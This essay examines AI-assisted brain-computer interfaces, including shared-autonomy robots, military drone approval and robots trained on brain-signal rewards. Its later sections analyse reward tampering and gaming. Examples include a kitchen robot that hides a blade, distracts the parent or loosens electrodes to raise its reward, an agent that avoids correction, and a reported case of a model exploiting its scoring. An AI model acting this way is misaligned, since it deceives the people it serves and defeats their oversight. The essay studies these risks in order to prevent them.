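In other systems, the person starts an action and the software carries it out, with no blending of commands. In *Feasibility and safety of shared EEG/EOG and vision-guided autonomous whole-arm exoskeleton control*, seven able-bodied people wore a motorised frame that could move their right arm through the steps of drinking water. They used brain signals or eye movements only to decide when each of five steps began, such as reaching for the cup or letting go of it, and the frame did the moving. On average, they took about two seconds to start a step.

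Users of NOIR, the Stanford system, choose the object, the action and the place. Zhang and colleagues tested it with three people on 20 activities, five of which only one person did. Tasks took 1.83 attempts on average. A successful attempt took about 20 minutes, and about 80% of that time went to the person's decisions and the decoding. A jaw-clench check let users catch the decoder's mistakes, so the researchers attribute the failures to users choosing the wrong action or place.

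NOIR's users also used the robot in ways its designers hadn't planned. The robot couldn't pick up a book lying flat on a table, so users had it push the book to the edge and grip it from the side. They also used the pushing action to cut a banana. The software worked out every movement, but the plans clearly came from the users.

The robot can take over some of the planning too. In NOIR 2.0, the AI model GPT-4o uses images from one earlier run of a task to propose the next object and action, and the user can accept the proposal instead of making the selection. Kim and colleagues tested this with one healthy person on three tasks, and the proposals were right 83% of the time. Compared with the original NOIR, total time fell by 46% and the time the person had to spend fell by 65%.

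Most of the time saved came from better decoding. The participant's time fell from about 12 minutes to 4.8 with the new decoder, and only to 4.2 when the proposals were added. Pouring tea took 12.6 minutes with the proposals and 8.9 without them, possibly because rejecting a wrong proposal and choosing again takes time. The participant was also repeating tasks the system had already seen, so the trial didn't test how well the proposals work when the person wants something new.

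Neuralink's 2026 prototype delegates far more, though to a computer program and not yet to a robot. It connects the implant to Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's xAI. Business Today's *Control computers with your thoughts* describes users calling up the agent by thinking "Hey Neuralink". According to the Russian article *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), the user then phrases a task mentally, and Grok takes over the computer's operating system to do it. Engineers tried this during 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who can no longer move or speak unaided. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one participant has tested it and that Neuralink hasn't published figures for its accuracy or reliability.

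In the same session, the engineers tested software that detects when the user is trying to speak. Until then, users had to press a physical button to start and stop the decoder, which ALS eventually makes impossible, so the change could help them greatly. But pressing the button was also a deliberate sign that the person wanted their speech decoded, and the software now has to infer that too.

The Russian article also gives an early result for one participant in the speech trial, who produced 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors. If that means 5.8% of words were wrong, and the errors were independent, a ten-word request would contain at least one wrong word about 45% of the time. Grok could often repair a garbled request from context but, like the robot that knows about the tea, it would do so by favouring what people usually ask for. Someone who wanted ten pizzas instead of two might therefore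 have trouble ordering them. Whether that matters depends on whether the agent shows the user what it is about to do and waits for an answer.

*A Conversational Brain-Artificial Intelligence Interface* (Meunier, Žák and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of delegation to people with cognitive impairments. The user gives a high-level intention and an AI agent works out the details, replacing some of the thinking that an ordinary BCI requires. People with cognitive impairments might have the most to gain, since ordinary BCIs often exclude them, but they might also find it hardest to notice when the agent gets a detail wrong.

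### Delegating without losing control

A taxi passenger decides where the taxi goes, even though the driver does the steering and braking. A defender of shared autonomy can argue that a brain link should work the same way. On this view, a person who supplies only a tiny share of the movement is still in control, as long as the robot follows their intention and changes course when they correct it.

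The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven developed a more exact version of this idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which deals with autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. Their tracking condition is that the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and the relevant facts of the situation. Their tracing condition is that an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who designed or operated the system and who understood what it could do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

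The tracking condition explains what is wrong with the robot that always brings tea. Suppose the woman has started taking a medicine that she shouldn't combine with tea. She now has a good reason to want water, but neither that reason nor her command affects what the robot does. The robot fails the condition despite succeeding on 90% of mornings. NOIR did much better with the book, because the robot's actions depended on a plan the person had just thought of.

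The condition doesn't require obedience, though. Suppose the parent in the kitchen selects "pick up the knife" and the robot carries it the long way round to keep it away from the child. That robot responds to the parent's reasons better than one that takes the shortest path. More AI can therefore mean more control in this sense, even as less of the movement comes from the parent's brain, provided the software supplies good judgement as well as good guesses.

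But the reasons don't have to be the user's, and the responsible person doesn't have to be the user. A manufacturer's engineers might understand the robot perfectly, and it might follow their reasons for keeping *a* at 0.9. The robot could then be under meaningful human control even though its user could hardly steer it. People who hope that a brain link will make a robot loyal to its wearer want the wearer in particular to have control, which this account doesn't require.

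Tracing can fail in an ordinary home too. If nobody has told the woman that the robot weighs her habits against her commands, she won't know why "left" doesn't work. The engineer who chose the weighting may never have considered someone who changes her drink for medical reasons.

The defence of delegation still seems right for taxis and for much of what household robots would do, but it depends heavily on the person being able to correct wrong guesses. The person has to notice the wrong guess and get a signal through before the harm is done. The software also has to accept the correction, which engineers can't take for granted with a more capable learning system.

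### Whose movement was that?

Whether people notice depends partly on their sense of agency, the feeling of being the one who causes an action. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (2015), Evans, Gale and colleagues had people use a BCI to control movement on a screen, then altered the displayed movement so that it differed from what the decoder had read. A mismatch usually made people feel less in control. But when the alteration corrected a poorly controlled movement, they could still feel strongly in control, and the feeling could grow with larger corrections.

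*Sense of agency for intracortical brain–machine interfaces* (Serino et al., 2022) reports a similar sensitivity to mismatches in one paralysed man with an implant. How strongly he felt that he had caused a movement depended on whether what he saw and felt matched the decoded command.

So people seem fairly good at noticing when a machine does something they didn't intend, but poor at judging how much of a good result was their own doing. The woman would probably notice the arm heading for the wrong cup. But on the other mornings she might credit herself with movements that came mostly from the software, and so overestimate how well she could redirect the arm in an emergency. An engineer could help by having the robot highlight the cup it has inferred as her target before the arm moves, and by letting her practise with the software's assistance turned off.

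### When the delegated decision is to kill

Armed forces have been interested in brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) for some time. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* examines AI-enabled BCIs among other technologies. In 2018 DARPA, the US military's research agency, started a programme to develop interfaces that able-bodied service members could use without surgery, for uses that could include controlling drones. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, has argued for keeping neurotechnology under human control.

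An operator wearing an EEG cap might supervise several armed drones. The software picks out a truck as a likely target, and a decoder looks for a brain signal that means "approve". If the operator wants to approve 10 of every 100 proposals and the decoder is right 95% of the time, which is better than most of the EEG decoders described so far, it would detect an average of 9.5 of the 10 approvals. It would also report an approval for 4.5 of the 90 proposals the operator wants to reject, so about a third of the strikes carried out would be against the operator's wishes.

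A perfect decoder wouldn't solve the problem, because the approval signal doesn't contain the operator's reasons. The laws of war require the operator to distinguish civilians from combatants and weigh the likely harm to civilians against the military advantage. If a child climbs into the truck after the operator has approved the strike, that is an overwhelming reason to stop. The software would have to recognise the child and treat that as a reason to stop, or leave enough time for the operator to see the child and call off the strike. The UCLA participants could correct a mistake by carrying a misplaced block back to where it came from, but a missile strike can't be reversed.

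The recorded brain signal might also make responsibility look clearer than it was. Investigators would find an entry showing that a named person had approved the strike. But the software had chosen the truck, and a decoder had inferred the approval. If the findings on agency carry over, the operator might still feel that the decision had been theirs. The commanders who deployed the system and the engineers who set its thresholds could have had at least as much influence on the result as the operator.

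Speed is the most obvious military reason for using brain signals, but a faster link only shortens the time between a decision and the machine's response. The operator still needs time to look at a possible target and think. Requiring a separate, deliberate confirmation, such as turning a key, would take perhaps a second and make a misread signal much less dangerous. The operator could still use the brain link to point a drone's camera. Some defensive weapons have to fire at incoming missiles before anyone could approve each shot, so human control over them depends on the people who decide in advance when and where to switch them on. Adding a brain signal would give the operator very little extra control over such a weapon.

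## What does a robot learn when brain signals are its reward?

Unlike commands and vetoes, rewards change a robot's policy, and robots have learned simple tasks from rewards based on error-related potentials (ErrPs). But this training favours behaviour that a decoder rates as unlikely to have looked wrong to the person, which can differ from behaviour the person would approve of.

### The training loop

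The robot tries a movement while a person watches, and a decoder uses the person's EEG to estimate the probability *p* that they saw an error. Before the next attempt, software turns *p* into a reward and adjusts the robot's policy so that movements that earn high rewards become more likely.

A movement also matters for what it makes possible later. Many learning methods therefore keep an estimate, *Q*, of the total reward the robot can expect after taking a given action in a given situation. They correct it after each try:

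new *Q* = *Q* + *η*(*r* + *γV* − *Q*)

Here *r* is the reward the robot has just received, and *V* is the highest total reward it expects from its current situation. The number *γ*, slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less, and *η* sets the size of the correction. If *Q* and *V* are both 5, *γ* is 0.9, *η* is 0.1 and the movement earns a reward of 0.2, then *Q* falls to 4.97. One such reward changes *Q* only slightly, but after many of them the robot will prefer a different action.

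An ErrP doesn't show what the robot should do instead, but a reward doesn't have to, as Xavier Fidêncio, Grün and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hybrid brain-computer interface using error-related potential and reinforcement learning*. A reward can also arrive after the movement has finished, when a veto would be too late. The software still has to work out which movement the reward applies to. An arm that receives 50 updates a second gets 40 of them during a 0.8-second EEG recording, and perhaps only a few of those caused the mistake.

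### Robots that learned from people watching them

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues, 2015), 12 people watched a device move step by step towards a target that only they knew. The device was a cursor, a simulated robot or a real robot arm. It began each run by moving at random and learned from the person's live EEG, which a decoder classified correctly about 73% of the time. In runs of 100 moves, the devices reached 12 or 13 practice targets on average, compared with about two for random movement. By the end, the real arm needed about twice as many moves as the shortest route required.

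Two years later, *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* described a real robot arm that learned which of three ready-made movements to make in response to each hand gesture. The seven users' brain signals were its only reward, apart from a short period of pre-training with simulated perfect feedback. The arm made about five mistakes in 60 actions on average, and more with people whose ErrPs the decoder often missed. False alarms did less harm, partly because the software was designed to give a positive reward only if two overlapping stretches of EEG both seemed free of an ErrP.

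Akinola and colleagues in 2020 and Xu and colleagues in 2021 also used ErrPs to speed up learning, in tasks such as navigation. In most of this early work, the robot had only a few actions to choose from at each step. Moving a seven-jointed arm around obstacles is much harder, because the arm can move in so many ways that it may rarely finish the task by chance and earn the reward for doing so.

### Two experiments at Korea University

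Kim, Shin and Lee tested whether a brain signal could fill this gap. Their simulated arm had to pick up a red can and carry it to a goal past a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle and some bread. A "sparse" reward gave the arm points only for finishing the task and deducted points for collisions. A "dense" reward added hand-designed points for staying close to an ideal path. The neural version instead added 1 − *p* to the sparse reward.

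The researchers trained each policy for 150,000 steps. They repeated the training five times for each type of reward and each of the 12 people whose EEG they used. The table shows the average success rates, with the spread after each ± sign.

| Reward | Early training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.01 ± 0.05 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| Neural | 0.02 ± 0.12 | 0.17 ± 0.30 | 0.39 ± 0.39 |
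| Dense | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.25 ± 0.41 | 0.54 ± 0.45 |

An improvement from 0 to 39% is large, although the paper is generous in calling the result comparable to the dense reward's 54%. The spreads are also very large. A success rate must lie between 0 and 100%, so a spread of 39 percentage points around an average of 39% probably means some policies succeeded most of the time and others almost never did.

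The paper presents the neural reward as a way to teach the arm people's preferences, such as keeping well clear of obstacles. The arm followed the ideal path slightly more closely with this reward than with the sparse one, with an average deviation of 0.45 instead of 0.52. But the researchers defined that path in advance, and they don't report asking any of the 12 people which paths they preferred.

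The follow-up is Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*. It uses a similar task, a longer training period of 250,000 steps and a different formula:

total reward = sparse reward + *α*(0.5 − *p*)

The number *α* sets how much the brain signal counts. The earlier formula added 0.5 at every step even when the decoder couldn't tell whether there was an error (*p* = 0.5). If a task ended as soon as the robot finished it, this would reward the robot for taking longer. The new formula adds nothing when *p* = 0.5. At *α* = 0.3, it subtracts 0.09 for a movement that probably looked wrong (*p* = 0.8) and adds 0.12 for one that probably didn't (*p* = 0.1).

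| Weight of brain signal, *α* | Success rate | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Success peaked at *α* = 0.3 and was lowest at 0.5. Even if each figure averaged 60 independent policies, chance could easily shift it by 0.06 in either direction, so we can conclude little from the differences between *α* = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The drop at 0.5 is harder to explain by chance. Kim, Shin and Jang think that such a high weight amplified the noise in the brain signal and made the arm too cautious.

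Collisions were also lowest at a weight of 0.5, which the paper takes as a sign that heavily weighted feedback promotes safety. This seems premature, because the spread is eight times the average, and an arm that completes only 14% of its tasks may spend less time near obstacles. Average collisions were higher at 0.1 and 0.2 than with no brain signal, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that small and moderate weights reduced collisions.

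In the July study, by contrast, the best weight was 0.7, the highest the researchers tried. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the two setups differ, but an engineer evidently can't assume that a weight that works in one will work in the other. To find a good weight, the engineer needs another measure of success, such as whether the can reached the goal.

### Nobody was judging the arm

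The November study also used a simulated arm and the same recordings of 12 people watching a different robot, so none of the 12 saw the behaviour their brain signals were meant to reward.

The two papers also don't explain how the software chose which stretch of recorded EEG to feed to the decoder as the arm moved. Neither does Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, a master's thesis on the July experiment. If the choice had nothing to do with what the arm was doing, the reward couldn't have carried any information about the arm's movements, and the improvement would need another explanation. If the software picked an "error" recording whenever the arm did something wrong, it was already detecting the arm's mistakes, and the EEG only added noise. The studies therefore show, at most, that an arm can learn from a reward about as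 unreliable as a decoded ErrP.

The recordings were two seconds long. If a live observer replaced them and gave one judgement every two seconds, judging 150,000 steps would take 83 hours. A live system could work with far fewer judgements, but each would then have to cover many steps.

More recent work has dealt with the matching problem but still relies on recordings. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) used data from 21 people who had watched or operated a simulated robot as it moved a cube. Their brain signals were recorded with functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track blood flow in the brain and is slower than EEG. The dataset paired each of the robot's actions with the signal recorded at the time, so each action was scored using the person's response to it.

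Adding this signal to the reward made little or no difference. Adding it directly to the *Q* estimates clearly helped, but only if the robot received the data early in its training. The decoder's training labels marked whether each action was close to what a near-optimal policy would have done, and Santaniello and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may have judged the actions differently. They name live feedback and a physical robot as the next steps.

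### Why a noisy reward can still teach

Suppose a robot earns 1 when the decoder finds no ErrP and 0 when it finds one. With a perfect signal, a right action earns 1 and a wrong action earns 0. If a fraction *e* of these labels flips at random, a right action earns 1 − *e* on average and a wrong one earns *e*. The difference is

(1 − *e*) − *e* = 1 − 2*e*

At *e* = 0.2, right actions earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2, so the difference shrinks from 1 to 0.6. After one try of each action, there is only a 64% chance that the right one has earned more. After 25 tries of each, the chance that the wrong one has earned at least as much is about two in a million. The difference disappears only when *e* reaches 0.5, and above that wrong actions earn more on average.

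This supports Iturrate and colleagues' claim that a decoder only has to do better than chance. At their 73% accuracy, the difference would be about 0.46 if the errors were random, and their devices learned within 100 moves. Santaniello and colleagues tested the idea by flipping their decoder's outputs at random, and the benefit shrank as they flipped more. Flipping half of the outputs should remove all the information from a yes-or-no label. But with half flipped, the robot still did about as well as with their three-level decoder, which mostly beat the version without brain signals. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the way the software altered the *Q* estimates.

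Random errors can still change what a robot learns if it has other rewards too. Suppose the kitchen robot can carry a teapot on a wide path or on a short one that passes close to the child, and it gets a bonus of 0.7 for taking the short path because that is quicker. With a perfect brain signal, the reward is 1 for the wide path and 0.7 for the short one. At *e* = 0.2, the wide path averages 0.8 and the short one 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9. The robot will learn to pass close to the child, and more practice will reinforce this. An engineer could make the wide path's average reward higher again by multiplying the brain signal by 1.2 or more, but this would also amplify its noise, which Kim, Shin and Jang blame for the poor results at *α* = 0.5.

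### Errors that don't average out

The calculation above assumes that the brain signal is equally likely to be wrong whatever the robot does. Suppose the robot brings the tea 100 times while it is learning. It takes the wide path 60 times, swings suddenly past the child's face 20 times, and carries the pot slowly and smoothly over the child's head 20 times. The table compares two brain signals, each right 80% of the time. The first makes errors at random. The second is always right about the wide path and the sudden swing but never registers the smooth carry as an error, because the smooth carry doesn't startle the parent.

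| What the robot does | Average reward, random errors | Average reward, errors only on the smooth carry |
|---|---|---|
| Wide path | 0.8 | 1 |
| Sudden swing past the child | 0.2 | 0 |
| Smooth carry over the child's head | 0.2 | 1 |

With random errors, the wide path clearly earns more reward. With the other signal, the wide path earns the same reward as smoothly carrying hot tea over the child's head, so even a tiny bonus for speed will make the robot choose to carry the tea over the child if that route is shorter. No amount of further training would correct this. As the robot switches to the smooth carry, the signal's accuracy falls from 80% to zero, although neither the parent nor the decoder has changed. Accuracy measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to accuracy afterwards, because training changes what the robot does.

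Real brain signals probably contain errors of this sort. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviews 13 laboratory studies of ErrPs in work with robots. In one study, ErrPs became weaker when people had a demanding mental task to do at the same time, and in another, when people were bored. If the robot makes most of its mistakes near the stove while the parent is busy cooking, many of those mistakes will earn high rewards.

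The reward can also mislead the robot when the decoder correctly detects an ErrP. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns what hand gestures mean. Suppose someone gestures "left", but the camera records "right" and the robot moves right. The person sees a mistake and produces an ErrP, the decoder detects it, and the robot gets a penalty, even though moving right was the correct response to the gesture the camera recorded. Some participants began to close their hand before finishing the gesture for "right", which made it look more like the one for "forward". If someone does this every time, the robot will keep getting misleading rewards for the same pair of gestures.

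Researchers can check for such errors if they think of them in advance. Iturrate and colleagues worried that their decoder might be picking up eye movements as people followed the device, and so rewarding movement in particular directions. But the decoder couldn't tell directions apart better than chance, and it worked just as well for targets to the left and right, although they had trained it only on targets above and below. This is good evidence against one kind of systematic error. A danger that the observer doesn't notice is much harder to test for, because someone else has to notice it.

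### What the reward trains

Training with the November formula increases the sum of the task reward and *α*(0.5 − *p*) in the situations the robot encounters during training. The robot therefore learns behaviour that scores well on the engineer's task reward and on a decoder's estimate of whether somebody perceived an error. The observer's wishes affect this behaviour only through the decoder's estimate.

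The robot's learning is also limited to the situations it encounters in training. Iturrate and colleagues' decoder worked for new targets, but the device went back to moving at random each time the target changed. In each run, it learned to reach one particular place rather than to go wherever the person wanted. Similarly, the kitchen robot might learn excellent paths around a three-year-old in a chair without ever earning a reward for how it moves when a child is crawling under the table.

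Donoso suggests a way to cover more situations, though the proposal is for training large AI models rather than robots. Engineers would train a separate program to predict people's brain responses and explicit ratings, then use its predictions as the reward. This program could score far more behaviour than people have time to watch, including a simulated child under a simulated table. But if its training data included no brain responses to that scene, its score would be a guess based on other scenes, and the robot would learn from that guess just as it would from a real response.

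## What happens when a capable system optimises the human signal itself?

A brain signal used as a reward is a proxy for what people value. A robot that can try only a few movements will usually raise the signal by doing its task well. A more capable system might find ways to raise it without doing the task, for instance by interfering with the person, the electrodes or the decoder. Reading the brain instead of the face blocks some of these shortcuts but not others.

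### Smiles and smiley faces

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed an early version of the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). He argued against controlling machines with laws like Isaac Asimov's, because laws are ambiguous and he didn't want "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted machines to value human happiness instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more intelligent machines as a fixed source of reward, to reinforce behaviour that made people happy. Hibbard himself recognised that a machine rewarded for average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people.

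In a 2006 draft book chapter, Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, used this proposal as an example of failure. He asked whether a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. These might match the system's learned pattern for happiness even though nobody was happy.

Hibbard (2006) replied by email that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do and would not be fooled by smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they require a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but unable to distinguish a smiley face from a human face.

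Yudkowsky (2006) answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as people would wish. Any capable system can tell a smiley face from a human face. Whether it counts both as smiles depends on the rule it learned from its examples, which contained no molecular smiley faces. In an earlier email, Yudkowsky (2006) had explained why people might not notice the wrong rule in time. While the machine is weak, it can't make smiley faces by the trillion, so nobody corrects it for doing so. Once it can, a few human frowns do little to offset the trillions of smiley faces it counts as smiles.

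By then Hibbard had changed his proposal. In a 2004 paper he described two learning processes. One learns to recognise happiness and is rewarded when people agree with its classifications. The other learns how to act and is rewarded for the happiness that the first recognises. Yudkowsky thought this had the same flaw, because the machine could now make tiny loudspeakers that play "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree about what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn this consensus. He gave up fixed recognition of happiness but still wanted happiness to be the reward.

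Hibbard seems right that a very capable machine would know that people don't regard a molecular smiley face as a happy person. But the machine can know this and still make smiley faces if its training has rewarded making them. His appeal to consensus works best if real people judge new cases before the machine acts on them, because otherwise the machine can produce signs of agreement as easily as signs of happiness.

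The philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave similar examples of what he calls "perverse instantiation": a system told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent grins, and one told to make them happy puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) equates this problem with what he calls corrupting the reward generator, which by then he was proposing ways to prevent.

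### From the face to the brain

Using a brain signal largely avoids the problem in Bostrom's first example. Paralysing the parent's face into a grin would not affect a decoder that detects error-related potentials (ErrPs), and an ErrP is much harder to fake than a smile.

It doesn't address the second case, in which the brain really is in the state the machine is designed to detect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains. The rats became so absorbed that they neglected food and sleep. A decoder that measured their pleasure perfectly would have indicated that they were doing very well.

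Hibbard's machine would have depended on what people noticed, how their brains responded, how their faces moved and what a camera recorded. A brain link leaves out the face and replaces the camera with electrodes. The robot can still affect what the parent sees, how their brain responds and what the equipment records, so Yudkowsky's objection applies to brain signals as it did to facial expressions.

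### Four ways the signal can miss what matters

The parent may not see the harm. Suppose the robot wipes the table with oven cleaner and leaves an invisible film where the child eats. The parent sees a clean table, so no ErrP occurs and the robot earns a high reward. A better decoder wouldn't detect the film, though a chemical sensor might.

They may also see exactly what the robot does and misjudge it. Suppose the robot puts a bowl of whole grapes in front of the three-year-old, and the parent is pleased because they don't know that a child this age can choke on them. Even if the interface read the parent's approval perfectly, the approval would be mistaken. The robot would need information from someone who knows about choking, and a reason to give that information more weight than the parent's reaction.

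Sometimes the reaction has nothing to do with the robot. For example, the doorbell may ring just as the robot moves the bread knife out of reach, and the parent's startled response then lowers the reward for a good movement. If the doorbell rings at random, the effect averages out over many evenings, but if the robot always clears the table at the hour when deliveries arrive, it may learn to leave the knife where it is.

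Lastly, the robot may change the person's reaction. People who are mentally busy can produce weaker ErrPs. If the robot happens to ask the parent a difficult question just before it swings the knife past the child, it may earn a higher reward than if it had stayed silent. Over time, it could learn to ask such questions whenever it is about to do something alarming, even with the decoder, the electrodes and the parent's brain all working normally.

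Engineers can look for the first three problems by comparing the signal with accidents, expert opinion and a record of what happened in the room. The fourth is harder to test for in advance, because it appears only once a system has found a way to influence the person.

More capable systems are more likely to find such ways because they consider more options. Suppose one plan in 1,000 earns a perfect reward by misleading the signal, every honest plan earns slightly less, and the robot always picks the highest-scoring plan it has thought of. If it considers ten randomly chosen plans, the chance that they include a misleading one is

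1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1%.

With 1,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%, even though the signal is correct for 99.9% of plans in each case. Accuracy that is ample for a robot with ten options can therefore be almost useless for one with thousands.

### The argument for tampering

Reward tampering means raising the reward by interfering with how it is produced or measured. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that sufficiently advanced systems would have a reason to do this. Everitt and colleagues reach a related conclusion with a shorter argument, because they assume that the system already maximises the reward it receives. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne's argument goes roughly as follows when applied to the kitchen.

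1. The robot works out what its rewards indicate, and plans ahead to bring about as much of that as it can.
2. It can think of more than one explanation for its rewards. A high reward might indicate that the child is safe, or it might be that the high number coming from the decoder is itself the thing to aim for.
3. Nothing the robot observes can rule out the second explanation.
4. The robot is able to raise the number without making the child any safer.
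5. It expects to gain more from doing this than it would lose.

It follows that the robot will interfere with the number.

The third premise is the least obvious. On most evenings the child is safe and the number is high, so both explanations fit. Suppose an electrode then slips, and the number stays high while the child is in danger. The robot can attribute this to a faulty measurement of the child's safety, or it can conclude that the number was what mattered all along. It learns about its goal only through its rewards, which are the number. In Cohen and colleagues' terms, the system can't separate the message from what the message refers to.

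Neither can the robot rule out that the child's safety is what matters, so the fifth premise depends on how it weighs the two possibilities. Suppose it gives 90% probability to the child's safety and 10% to the number. The number averages 0.9 on an ordinary evening, and loosening an electrode would raise it to 1. The expected gain is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.01.

If loosening the electrode also makes the child less safe by an amount *c* on the same scale, the expected loss is 0.9*c*, and the robot gains overall if *c* is below about 0.011. So a robot that is probably aiming at the right thing will still interfere when doing so barely reduces the child's safety, but it will leave the electrode alone if it expects the parent's supervision to make a real difference to the child. The argument is strongest for systems that can protect the child, or whatever else people care about, just as well without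 the signal.

*AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, a later essay by one of the paper's three authors, lists six assumptions behind the full argument, which concludes that the system kills everyone. The essay assigns a probability to each assumption and to various possible futures, and puts the probability of such a catastrophe above 35%. A reader who doubts one of the assumptions will get a much lower figure. Tampering with the signal requires less, because a robot can loosen an electrode without defeating humanity.

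### Where a robot could interfere

The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three targets for tampering: the program that computes the reward, the people whose feedback trains that program, and the program's inputs. In a brain link, the program is the decoder together with the formula that turns its error probability *p* into a reward. The inputs cover everything that happens before the decoder, including the parent.

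| Target | What the kitchen robot might do |
|---|---|
| Inputs, through the parent's eyes | Hold a plate so that it hides the blade |
| Inputs, through the parent's attention | Ask a difficult question before a risky movement |
| Inputs, through the electrodes | Brush against the cap's cable so that the signal goes flat |
| Feedback used to train the decoder | Startle the parent during harmless movements, so that the decoder learns to treat alarm as normal |
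| The reward program | Replace the decoder with one that always reports *p* = 0 |

Everitt and colleagues doubt that isolating or encrypting the reward will stop increasingly capable systems from tampering with it. They look instead for designs in which the system has nothing to gain from tampering.

They illustrate these with an agent that moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the reward program is initially set to reward rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the setting. The agent can also step on two squares that change the settings directly. An agent that simply maximises its reward will set the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, and then collect both.

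One remedy is for the agent to judge future plans by its present reward program, so that it gains nothing by switching to a more generous one later. How such an agent responds to correction depends on how it predicts its own later behaviour. If it foresees that a correction will change that behaviour, it will avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. If it plans as though its later choices will still follow the present program, it has no reason to avoid the correction or to change the settings itself, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. These are mathematical results about ideal agents, and engineers would still have to turn them into training methods for robots.

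This remedy doesn't protect the inputs. If the robot loosens an electrode, today's decoder will still give high scores to the flat signal. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes scoring the system's own model of the world instead of its raw observations. A robot that has pulled out the cable and can see the blade near the child would then score its situation as bad, whatever the decoder's output. That seems a sensible way to prevent self-deception, but somebody still has to supply the rule that scores the robot's model. If the robot learns this rule from brain signals, it may have a new reason to influence them. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes how a system that learns its values could shift the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy. For example, a robot might gradually get the parent used to a messier and more dangerous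 kitchen.

In his 2014 book, Hibbard suggests judging outcomes from the perspective of people at a different time. The robot could estimate how the parent would have reacted a year ago, before it had any influence on them, to the kitchen as it is tonight. This would work against gradual changes in the parent's standards, but it would also ignore anything the parent has since learned that justifies a new standard, such as facts about grapes.

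Using a person's brain as the source of reward creates a further difficulty for these designs. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions, but a parent also acts on the world directly. If the robot makes the parent calmer, the reward may rise, but the parent may also leave the room, and the robot could benefit from an empty kitchen in other ways. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may not fully hold in many settings, and a reward from a living person is a clear case.

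### Does a trained robot pursue its reward?

Many people would reject the argument's first premise, because a policy trained with rewards need not aim to get them. Dogs trained with treats, for example, don't usually break into the treat cupboard. Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview with the paper's first author, includes a question about whether such systems really optimise reward. The analysis by Everitt and colleagues doesn't settle this question, because it covers only agents that do maximise reward.

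The objection is strong for a robot that stops learning before it enters the home. The simulated arm in the Korea University experiments, for example, no longer needed a reward once it had finished training, so it would have had nothing to tamper with. Its training might have given it a harmless tendency to keep to wide paths. But training might also give a robot a tendency to keep the parent calm, and the robot could then hide the blade behind a plate without seeking a reward.

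A robot that keeps learning at home can also learn to tamper with the signal by accident. Suppose its movements usually receive a reward of about 0.7. Then its elbow catches the cap's cable, the signal goes flat, the decoder reports *p* = 0.05 and the robot receives 0.95. The training program makes that movement slightly more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot will catch the cable regularly, even if it cannot plan ahead and does not know what the cable does. Engineers can prevent this particular mistake by withholding the reward whenever the signal goes flat, but only if they anticipate it.

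In a 2021 revision of their paper, Everitt and colleagues wrote that the learning agents of the time mostly weren't capable enough to tamper with the measurement. That is less reassuring now. A June 2026 report by the research organisation METR gives evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a capable system, exploited the way its work was scored, although the report concerns software tasks and not robots. Exploiting a badly designed score is also different from interfering with the measurement, but both involve getting high scores in ways the designers didn't intend.

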